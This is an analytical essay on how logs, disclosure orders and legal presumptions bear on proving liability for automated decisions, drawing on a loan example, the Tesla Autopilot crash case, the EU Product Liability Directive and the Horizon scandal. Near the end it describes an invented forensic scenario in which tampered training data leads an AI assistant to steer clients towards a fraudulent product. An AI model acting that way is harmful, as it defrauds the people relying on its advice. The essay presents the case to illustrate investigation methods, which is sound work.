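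The loan refusal is a similar case. Suppose the supplier had noticed its mistake and sent a corrected figure of $10,000 on the morning of the decision. The lender's files would then contain both figures, and the applicant could not show that the wrong one led to the refusal without knowing which one the model used.

In this case, though, the applicant could work it out. The formula is known, and with an income of $50,000 only a debt of $30,000 gives a score of 0.73. Nobody had to record the link, because the rest of the record implies it. Janssen partly allows for this by accepting a "functionally equivalent form" of the two features. That makes the criterion more plausible but also harder to refute, because almost any record that answers the question could be said to contain the equivalent of a link. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion could be trivial if the records companies already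 keep have both features.

The criterion is also stricter than the standard a civil court would apply. Janssen writes that a record with neither feature can raise a suspicion but cannot establish a finding. A civil judge only has to think the finding is more likely true than not, and can consider other evidence alongside the log. If B's message quoted the unpublished price of the deal one minute after A had read it, many judges would infer a leak even without a trail between the two.

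Janssen presents the two features as necessary but not sufficient for a sound finding, because a record can have both and still be incomplete, mislabelled or dishonest. The criterion also does not cover evaluative questions, such as whether a system is fair. Whether a lender took reasonable care is surely another such question, so the criterion can help establish the facts behind a finding of negligence but not the finding itself.

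Janssen has planned an experiment to test the idea, in which three panels of specialists in fields such as data protection and auditing would examine the same cases. One panel would get a plain log, another the log with a trail showing where data came from, and the third a record with both the trail and the legal categories. Participants could answer yes, no or "cannot determine". If the panel with the plain log did as well as the one with the full record on questions that depend on relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July version has no results, and Janssen had not yet recruited the panels. For now the only support for the criterion is four worked examples, and in each one Janssen assumes from the start that the plain log lacks the information needed.

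### Proof that nobody altered the log

A claimant may also suspect that the company has tampered with its log. One protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and even a slight change to the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If the lender changed a review time from 20 seconds to five minutes, the hash of that entry would no longer match the one stored in the next. The lender could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so the chain works best when someone outside the company regularly receives a copy of the latest hash.

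An intact chain proves only that the entries are the ones the system originally wrote. In the loan example, the supplier's mistaken debt figure of $30,000 was in the log from the start, so the chain would preserve it. The chain also wouldn't reveal a telephone call in which the applicant warned the lender about the figure if nobody had logged the call. Janssen similarly notes that a provably unaltered log may not show whether the information barrier held. The tamper-proof logs that companies advertise are useful for settling disputes about whether a record was altered, but they don't establish who was at fault.

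### Decisions spread over several agents and suppliers

So far the lender has had one model and one log, but many newer systems divide the work among several agents. One might collect an applicant's documents, another extract the debts, a third ask an outside company for a score, and a fourth write the letter. Even if each agent kept an accurate log of its own work, there might be no record that the third agent used the debt figure the second one extracted. A shared case number, attached to every step, would let an investigator put the steps in order. Each agent would also have to record where it got its data, because the case number alone wouldn't show which output became which input.

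Solozobov calls this problem evidence fragmentation. The paper compares four types of system against a template for decision records with six groups of fields. A system of fixed, human-written rules can fill five of the six almost automatically, but a system of agents fills none reliably. The scores come from analysing how such systems work rather than from inspecting real ones, so the exact numbers do not mean much. It is still believable that agent systems are harder to document, because the trail of evidence can break each time one agent hands a task to another. Janssen notes that it can also break within a step, for example when an agent summarises several documents and the summary no longer shows which fact came from which.

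The records needed to trace a decision may also be held by different companies. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a partner bank to examine hiring software built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers, scores how well each candidate matches the job, and produces a shortlist for a recruiter. If the model misses a candidate's last job when it reads the CV, the recruiter's records will show only that the candidate was not on the shortlist, and the scoring log will show a poor match. The mistake is visible only in the information extracted from the CV, which the software company may not have kept.

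Under the AI Act, the company that builds the hiring system, called the provider, is responsible for its compliance, even though it may know little about the model inside it. Punzi and colleagues warn that these gaps make it harder for the provider to gather evidence of compliance and for the employer to oversee the system. The amended Article 25 partly addresses this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model within it to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give, so that the provider can comply with the Act. The contract need not require the supplier to keep records of individual decisions, so a careful provider would have to ask for that as well.

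### What record-keeping costs

A full record of a loan decision reveals a good deal about the applicant's private life to anyone who can read it, including a thief or a curious employee. European data protection law therefore requires organisations to record only the personal data they need for a given purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Neither principle forbids keeping evidence for possible lawsuits, but they make it hard to justify keeping everything forever in case it proves useful.

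The conflict is sharpest for sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that investigators need to check a model for bias. The amended AI Act allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. However, they must not give other parties access to it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These rules are sensible protections for the people in the data, but they may also remove the evidence a later claimant would need to show that the model had been biased.

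A lawsuit can override an organisation's deletion plans. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. Now it had to keep many of them, although the users were not part of the dispute and some had presumably deleted the conversations because they were private. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

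The publishers had a real interest in the evidence, and deletion would have been irreversible. But the order shows that an organisation that collects detailed logs cannot rely on its deletion policy to protect people. It also suggests that organisations should decide in advance which fields they need to resolve disputes. A lender that keeps the debt figure, its source and the model version has less need to keep every message the applicant sent.

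Record-keeping also affects the people whose work it documents. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) argue that before organisations can record an activity, they must divide it into steps that a computer can track and get employees to work in those steps. Employees then adapt to what the computer tracks, and whatever does not fit its categories tends to go unnoticed. In their example, employers track office attendance by entry card, and some workers tap in, have a coffee and leave.

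In a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who work with algorithmic systems, 87% said their organisations recorded information about their systems automatically, and 47% said the records were used to monitor or improve staff performance. Asked about the effects, 22% said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, often for the better, for instance by taking more care over documentation. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit.

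The survey is only suggestive, because Chappidi and colleagues recruited the participants through an online platform, most had no more than five years' experience, and they were describing their colleagues from memory. It does not show how often evasion makes records unreliable. Still, the problem is easy to imagine at the lender. If managers started logging how long reviewers spent on each application, to prove that the reviews were real, some reviewers would probably leave the file open while they did something else, and a court would then see logs that overstated their review time.

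Lenders could reduce the cost and the intrusion by keeping complete records for only a sample of decisions, and Solozobov's template allows for this, with lighter records for the rest. Sampling may be adequate for monitoring a system, but it works badly for individual claims. If a lender keeps full records for one decision in 20, 95% of refused applicants will have no full record. It might be better to keep the main fields for every decision, store names separately, restrict who can see the records, and delete them when the time for bringing a claim has passed.

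## Obtaining the records, and deciding the case when they are missing

A lender can keep a complete record of a decision and still not show it to the applicant it turned down. Courts deal with this in two main ways. They can order a party to hand over evidence, which English lawyers call disclosure and American lawyers call discovery. If the evidence never appears, they can sometimes assume that it would have hurt the party that should have produced it. Both came up in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, in which Tesla maintained for more than a year that it did not have the most important data.

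### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, a system that can steer the car and control its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal (2026), and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing with her beside the SUV.

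McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides Leon family in a separate case. Angulo and the family alleged in their claim against Tesla that Autopilot was defective, so they needed to know what the car had detected. Immediately after the crash, the car's computer had packed its camera images and other data into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and uploaded it to the company's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article from August 2025, that the server confirmed it had the file and the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

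About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and its media unit to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

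The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the rest of the dispute. The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing camera and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot. It said it had searched its servers using the identification numbers of the car's computer and of the trip, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no more log data. That August the plaintiffs obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol. After an inspection in October, their experts recovered the entire snapshot and proof that the car had sent it to Tesla. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along.

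A hacker known online as greentheonly found the file in a few minutes at a Starbucks near Miami airport, using a forensic copy of the computer's contents.

The plaintiffs claimed that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the file from the servers, that the company had talked the police investigator out of requesting it, and that it had later tried to overwrite the car's copy. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed anything. In April 2025 she called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. She refused to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the alleged defect as proved, partly because the plaintiffs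 now had everything they had asked for, with three months left before the trial.

At the trial, the jury watched a video that greentheonly had made from the snapshot. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through where the couple stood. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video helped Tesla because an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. A car travelling at 62 mph covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. That is very little time for a driver who looks up only when an alarm sounds, though one watching the road could have seen the danger earlier. The snapshot could show what the car detected and when, but the jury still had to decide whether a reasonably safe car would have done more.

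In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the claimant. Tesla's total was about $243 million.

Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal, points out in its brief that the case went to trial only on strict liability. The 33% is therefore not a finding that Tesla was careless. The punitive damages do imply fault, because Florida law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, but the jury made no specific findings about what Tesla had done wrong.

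It is also unclear how much the missing file contributed to the verdict. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about how the company handled the data. By Tesla's account, Judge Bloom ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla's objection is reasonable, because a company can lose a file about a safe car as easily as one about a dangerous car, and strict liability depends on whether the car was defective. But people sometimes hide evidence because they know what it will show, and the jury was entitled to hear that argument even though the judge herself had not found a cover-up.

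Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $127 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

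The case only partly supports the idea that nobody can prove liability without records. The plaintiffs' lawyers had been preparing for trial without the snapshot, so they evidently thought they had a viable claim. They would have had to rely on the other logs, the camera video, McGee's admissions and expert evidence about the design. With the snapshot, they could argue far more precisely about what the car had detected.

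### Orders to disclose, and their limits

The plaintiffs could show that Tesla was mistaken only because the car held a second copy of the file. Most people affected by automated decisions have no such copy. A rejected loan applicant has a refusal letter, and if the lender searches its servers badly and reports that it has no record of the debt figure, the applicant can't take the servers to an outside expert. Recovering the data may be getting harder even for cars. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it after a similar accident today.

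Claimants can ask the court to order a more thorough search, but judges must weigh the likely value of the evidence against the cost of finding it. American federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, considering factors such as the sum at stake and which side has better access to the information. In the loan example, a court would probably order the lender to produce the applicant's file, the model version and the reason for the 0.80 threshold. It might well refuse a request for the repayment histories of every borrower in the training data, which would cost more to produce, intrude on other people's privacy, and reveal little about one wrong debt figure. That request would be much easier to justify if the applicant claimed that the model itself was badly trained.

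If the provider objects that its formula is a trade secret, the court can still order it to disclose the formula to only the lawyers and an independent expert, or to hand over a version with the irrelevant parts blacked out. An expert can then check the calculation without the provider's competitors seeing it. These arrangements work less well for a claimant who has no lawyer or can't afford an expert.

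Many European countries give claimants much less access than American courts do, and may require them to identify the documents they want. That is difficult when only the company knows what its software records. EU competition law has tried to address this problem for victims of price-fixing. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases*, the EU's Court of Justice expects these claimants to show that harm and causation are plausible, using the evidence reasonably available to them. National courts may then reject broad requests to prevent "fishing expeditions". This case law is not about defective products, but the EU's product liability rules use similar language, so it probably shows how courts will read them.

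### When the evidence is gone

Companies routinely delete data, and privacy law often requires them to, so deleting evidence is not always wrong. In American law, the duty to preserve evidence begins when someone knows, or should know, that it may be relevant to future litigation. A federal court stated this rule in *Schmidt v. Shifflett*, a New Mexico case about a collision and a driver's missing phone data. A serious crash gives a carmaker reason to expect a lawsuit almost immediately, but a lender that refuses thousands of applicants a week usually has no reason to expect one from any particular applicant. If the lender deletes a refused applicant's log after six months and the first complaint arrives in the seventh, it has probably not breached this duty.

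For electronic evidence, American federal courts apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its current form since 2015. It works in stages:

1. The court asks whether a party should have preserved the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost it as a result. If another source can replace the information, the rule does not apply.
2. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures to cure that harm, but no more than necessary. For example, it might let the other side present evidence about the loss.
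3. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

Even gross carelessness is not enough for the third stage. In *Collins v. AutoZone, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada found that AutoZone had destroyed evidence and that the loss had harmed Collins's case, but it did not find that AutoZone had intended to deprive him of the evidence. Without a finding of intent, the rule does not allow a court to presume that the lost evidence would have helped the claimant.

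It is difficult to prove that a party intended to destroy evidence when software deleted it automatically. Sidley's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd* summarises a 2022 case in which an automatic process had erased relevant evidence. The judge found that BrandTotal had been at least negligent and let the jury decide whether its failure to preserve the evidence was intentional. If the jury thought it was, it could draw an inference against the company. BrandTotal also had to pay 75% of what Meta had spent on seeking sanctions.

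In the most severe cases, a party that fails to keep the evidence loses the lawsuit. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide. AllRide left automatic deletion running on its email server, which destroyed emails across the company from before mid-March 2019. It learned of this in mid-June but did not tell the court until August, the night before a hearing about evidence it had not handed over. The judge struck out the defences of AllRide and two individuals and entered default against all three, so WeRide did not have to prove at trial that they were liable.

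Because the plaintiffs in Benavides had recovered the file, Judge Bloom applied the part of Rule 37 on disobeying orders to produce evidence, rather than Rule 37(e). Under that part, a default judgment also requires wilfulness or bad faith, which judges sometimes find. Electrek reports that in another lawsuit against Tesla, the company's lawyers wrote in June 2025 that they had found no test incident reports, although Tesla's procedures required employees to write them. The judge called this "not credible" and an apparently intentional misrepresentation.

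The requirement of intention protects honest companies from losing a lawsuit because of a software setting. It also means that when a company carelessly loses evidence, the person who needed it bears the consequences. English courts can be more generous to claimants. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's worker claimed that noise on board had damaged his hearing. The employer had failed in its duty to measure the noise, then argued that the worker could not prove it had been excessive. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach of duty has deprived the claimant of evidence risks adverse findings. It would judge the worker's evidence generously and the employer's critically.

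The same reasoning could help a claimant when nobody recorded how the decision about them was made, but only if the defendant had a duty to make that record. Keefe's employer had a duty to measure noise. It's much less clear that a British lender owes applicants a duty to log which debt figure its model used. Keefe also gave his own evidence of how loud the ships were, whereas an applicant can't testify about what happened inside a lender's computer.

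### The EU's disclosure rule for defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, combines disclosure orders with presumptions. The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant hid anything on purpose. The directive covers products first sold or used from 9 December 2026, a date the EU has corrected from one day later in the original text. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which will therefore cover most cars on the road for years. However, a substantial modification, which can include a software update, can make an old product count as a new one.

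EU member states must write the directive into their own laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of starting. Baird (2026) gave the same count in September. Northern Ireland must also apply the directive (CMS, *Transposition Time Updates*). If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

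The disclosure rule in Article 9 applies once the claimant has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. A crash victim might meet the plausibility test with a police report and evidence that the car did not brake. They would not need to know what had gone wrong in the software, since the disclosure is meant to reveal that.

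A defendant that shows it needs evidence to answer the claim, such as the phone records of a driver who blames the car, can likewise obtain it from the claimant. In either case, the court must weigh the interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, and must have the power to protect trade secrets. The protective measures mentioned in the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, include restricting who may see documents or attend hearings, and supplying redacted copies or transcripts.

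Courts can also require evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The recitals extend disclosure to documents that the defendant must create by compiling or sorting material it already has. The form of the evidence could matter as much as access to it. The plaintiffs in Benavides alleged that Tesla had deliberately produced some data in an unsearchable and unusable format. Under Article 9, a claimant could ask for a readable timeline instead of thousands of lines of machine output.

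Article 9 leaves several matters to national law, including how specific a request must be, how to treat evidence held by third parties, and what penalties apply for refusing to comply. Reed Smith notes that some countries are writing special disclosure rules while others rely on existing procedure. It also reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than current Belgian law. According to the *PLD Implementation Tracker*, disclosure and the presumptions about proof are particularly challenging for German law.

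### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, but lists situations in which the court must presume the defect or the causal link. The claimant must always prove the damage.

| What must be true first | What the court presumes | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | The product was defective | A carmaker ignores an order to produce its crash data |
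| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | A machine lacks the logging equipment that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, or in ordinary circumstances, caused the damage | The product was defective | A glass bottle explodes when someone picks it up |
| The product is defective, and this kind of damage is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage | A car with faulty brakes runs into the vehicle in front |
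| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or the link is likely | The defect, the link, or both | A patient would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system |

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. It can dispute the facts behind the presumption, for instance by showing that it did disclose the evidence or that the safety rule concerned a different danger. It can also accept those facts and disprove the conclusion drawn from them. For example, a carmaker that had lost its crash data might produce other evidence that the car worked properly, or that the driver had switched the system off. Article 10 does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be.

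Even if the presumption stands, the maker can avoid liability under Article 11 by proving, for example, that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. This defence is unavailable if the defect came from software, including updates, that was still under the maker's control.

The first presumption is tougher on companies than the American rules because its wording does not require intention or bad faith. If a case like Benavides arose under the directive, a court could presume that Autopilot was defective because Tesla had failed to produce the snapshot, even if Tesla had only been careless in searching for it. Tesla might reply that it eventually handed over the data, and Article 10 does not settle whether late disclosure removes the presumption. A court that applied the presumption would also have to decide whether the defect had caused the crash. The fourth presumption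 could help the victims with this, but only "where it has been established" that the product is defective. Courts will have to decide whether a presumed defect counts as established.

The gap is bigger when the evidence no longer exists. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a log that the maker deleted years ago is arguably not at its disposal. On that reading, a maker that deleted its logs before the lawsuit avoids the presumption it would face for ignoring a disclosure order. A judge might avoid this result by applying national rules on destroyed evidence, or by deciding that the deletion has made proof excessively difficult. Under the recitals, a product is presumed defective if it lacks logging equipment that the law requires, but this doesn't cover a maker that erased logs its product had recorded.

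The last presumption matters most for machine learning, because it can apply even when the maker has disclosed everything. The court considers how complex the product, the technology, the data and the causal link are. The claimant has to argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain which features of the AI system cause it. The claimant must also show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely.

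How much the presumption helps depends on the country. According to the recitals, national law often demands a high degree of probability, and where it does, "likely" is an easier test. In Ireland, the civil standard is already the balance of probabilities, so a claimant who can show that a defect is more likely than not may have little need for the presumption. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on national rules that are more or less strict than its own. Businesses are also uneasy about the vagueness. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on Article 10.

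These rules would not help the applicant in the loan example, because the directive does not cover that kind of loss. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. A refused loan is pure economic loss, and a refused job is economic loss or discrimination. The directive would cover a medically recognised psychological illness caused by a refusal. Even then, the applicant would have to show that the scoring software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that test does not fit a wrong debt figure well.

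### The proposal for claims based on fault

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law for claims like the loan applicant's, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault easier to prove under national law without introducing strict liability. It would have applied to any kind of loss that national law already compensated, including discrimination and, in some countries, pure economic loss.

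Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence about them. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The court would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if the claimant established the fault, showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and proved that the output had caused the damage. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption of causation. For high-risk systems, the defendant could also have avoided it by showing that the claimant had enough evidence and expertise to prove the link without the presumption.

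Suppose the provider's instructions had required a threshold of 0.70, and the lender had carelessly ignored them. The applicant could have used that as the fault, and a court might have presumed that it led to the refusal. The wrong debt figure would have been harder to use. The proposal had a rule for deployers that fed a system irrelevant data, but a person's debt is relevant to a loan even if the number is wrong. The applicant would probably have had to find a duty in national law to check bought-in data and prove that the lender had breached it.

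The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, a crash victim can benefit from EU presumptions about a defect and doesn't have to prove fault, while a refused applicant who must prove fault gets no equivalent help from EU liability law.

Discrimination law fills some of this gap. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, EU law requires the defendant to prove that there was none. In the Danfoss case of 1989, employees could not tell how their employer had calculated their wages. The Court of Justice held that if women in a fairly large group earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that its pay system was not discriminatory, so an employer that couldn't explain its system would lose.

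In *Meister* (2012), the same court considered the case of a rejected job applicant who suspected discrimination and wanted to know whom the employer had hired instead. It held that EU law did not entitle her to that information, but that a court could take the employer's refusal to provide any information into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination. The reasoning in both cases would apply easily to hiring software, although neither involved an algorithm. It does not help an applicant who was refused a loan because of an error unrelated to a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity.

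### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Presumptions can also favour the computer and the organisation that runs it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts in the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Much of the evidence came from Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office treated these as money that the sub-postmasters had taken or lost.

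Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission had recommended repealing this requirement because it was impractical, particularly as computers became more complicated. After the repeal, courts relied on a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time. To challenge this, the accused had to produce some evidence that the machine might have been faulty, but did not have to prove that it was. The prosecution then had to prove that the machine was reliable.

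This burden was hard to meet because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults. Fujitsu kept records of known errors, and more detailed transaction data could have helped to show whether a shortfall was real. The Post Office often failed to obtain or disclose such material. A sub-postmaster who insisted that the computer was wrong had only the branch's paperwork and their own word, and the computer's figures made their word look unreliable.

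Civil courts made the same kind of mistake. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster from Bridlington who had no lawyer at the trial, to repay about £26,000 that Horizon showed as missing. The judge held that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. He also had to pay about £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

A High Court judge found in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. Reform is difficult because nearly every prosecution now includes text messages, photographs or other digital records,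 and few people want to require an expert to certify every telephone. The Ministry therefore asked how to separate these everyday records from evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's.

Horizon did not use machine learning, and a court could have learned a good deal from its error records without any advanced method of explanation. The case therefore strongly supports disclosure, but it gives weaker support to the view that every computer record needs an explanation before a court may use it. It also shows that an organisation with plenty of records can still cause false findings of fault if it withholds the ones that cast doubt on the rest.

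### Who has to explain

A presumption mostly changes who needs the explanation. Without a presumption, a crash victim has to find out why the car failed to brake. If a court presumes a defect, the carmaker has to show that the car was not defective, which may be easiest to do by explaining what the car did. The carmaker usually has the data, the engineers and a working copy of the software, so it can investigate more cheaply and with a better chance of success.

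In some cases, though, a presumption replaces an explanation. If neither side can work out what an AI system did, Article 10 still allows the victim to win by showing that a defect is likely. The court can then award compensation without learning what went wrong, but the engineers still do not know what to repair, and nobody has shown that they were careless.

A court that decides cases this way will make mistakes, and how many depends on how often defendants can rebut the presumption when it is false. Suppose 100 people sue over crashes that nobody can reconstruct, and a defect caused 40 of them. If the claimants have to prove the defect, they all lose, and the court is wrong 40 times. If the court presumes a defect and no carmaker can rebut this, they all win, and the court is wrong 60 times. The presumption reduces mistakes only if carmakers can clear themselves in at least 21 of the 60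 cases without a defect. Requiring claimants to show first that a defect is likely should help, by removing many of the weaker claims. Legislators could also accept more mistaken rulings against carmakers if they think it is worse to leave an injured person without compensation than to make a carmaker pay by mistake.

The English presumption, by contrast, favoured the side that controlled the records and required the other side to produce the first evidence of a fault. It also applied in criminal trials, where a mistake could put an innocent person in prison. Both points suggest that courts should be much more reluctant to presume that a computer is right than to presume that a company with unexplained missing data is wrong.

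Even a well-designed presumption settles only the issue it covers. If a law presumed that the wrong debt figure had caused the loan refusal, the lender would have to produce the figure its model used and show that it would have refused the loan anyway. The applicant would still have to prove that the lender had been careless to rely on the supplier's data without checking it.

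## Replaying the decision to find the cause and the responsible party

Once the applicant's lawyers have the records, they can test what caused the refusal by replaying the decision, which means running the same system again on the recorded inputs, either unchanged or with something altered. Replay is one of the main techniques of AI forensics, which tries to establish what an AI system did, and why, after something has gone wrong. The field is young, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls its process for these investigations a "first scaffold, not a validated standard", because nobody has yet evaluated it on a range of real cases.

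### The procedure

A careful replay goes roughly like this:

1. Preserve the system before anyone changes it, including the model, its settings, and the data and documents it used.
2. Confirm that the preserved version is the one that made the decision.
3. Run it on the recorded inputs with nothing altered, and check that it reproduces the original output.
4. Change one element, such as an input or the threshold, and run it again. Put that element back before changing another.
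5. If a change reverses the decision, find out who controlled that element.

The unaltered run is worth doing even though the original output is already known, because it can expose a mistake in the earlier steps. In the loan example, the expert should get a score of 0.73. An expert who gets 0.76 probably has the version that the provider retrained a month later.

Investigators need to preserve evidence quickly because some of it lasts only moments. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run a model may change within a single request. The full text that a language model received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Logs and document collections last longer, and the model itself and its training data last longest. Investigators should therefore collect the short-lived evidence first, even if the training data would be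 more informative. But the short-lived evidence often exists only if someone set up logging before the incident, and the provider usually holds the durable evidence.

### What an investigator can do with different levels of access

Computer scientists often describe access to a system as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Investigators often have mixed access, such as to the logs but not the prompts.

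| Access | What the investigator has | What a replay could show about the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box) | The model's internals and its training data | How the model calculated the score, and perhaps whether poor training data made it weigh debt too heavily |
| Partial (grey-box) | Logs, inputs, settings and documents, but not the model's internals | Whether the wrong debt figure or the threshold changed the result, if the provider will run the old version |
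| Query-only (black-box) | The ability to submit applications and see the results | Whether a different debt figure would change the decision today |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider has full access and links the behaviour to training examples that someone had tampered with. The firm, using its own logs and documents, finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which makes that explanation less likely but does not identify the right one. A regulator that can only query the assistant can show that it behaves badly, but can't tell whether the cause is in the model or in what the firm fed it. Even the provider's finding is uncertain, because methods for tracing a large model's behaviour to particular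 training examples are approximate, and the paper treats their results as indications rather than automatic proof.

An investigator who can only query a system can still learn a good deal by changing one thing at a time. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that consult a record of their earlier actions and the scores those actions earned. Swapping the scores between actions changed the agents' decisions, but moving each action together with its score to a different place in the record did not. The researchers could conclude, without seeing inside the model, that the agents were responding to which score belonged to which action and not to the order of the entries.

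Someone testing the lender's system in this way would find that it approves an applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt of up to $12,500, and refuses one with more debt. But they could not tell whether the provider or the lender had made the system so strict. A formula that started from 0.50 instead of 0.60, combined with a threshold of 0.70 instead of 0.80, would give every applicant the same decision. Then the provider's formula would be harsher and the lender would be following the provider's advice. The investigator needs to see the score or the threshold to tell which version the lender used.

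### What prevents an exact replay

Many companies use models that run on a provider's servers, and the provider may update or withdraw a model without telling them. An investigator may then have every input but be unable to run the model that received them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, time-stamped record linking each output to the exact model version, settings and documents that produced it. The EU AI Act's logging rules have a similar aim but do not define such a mechanism.

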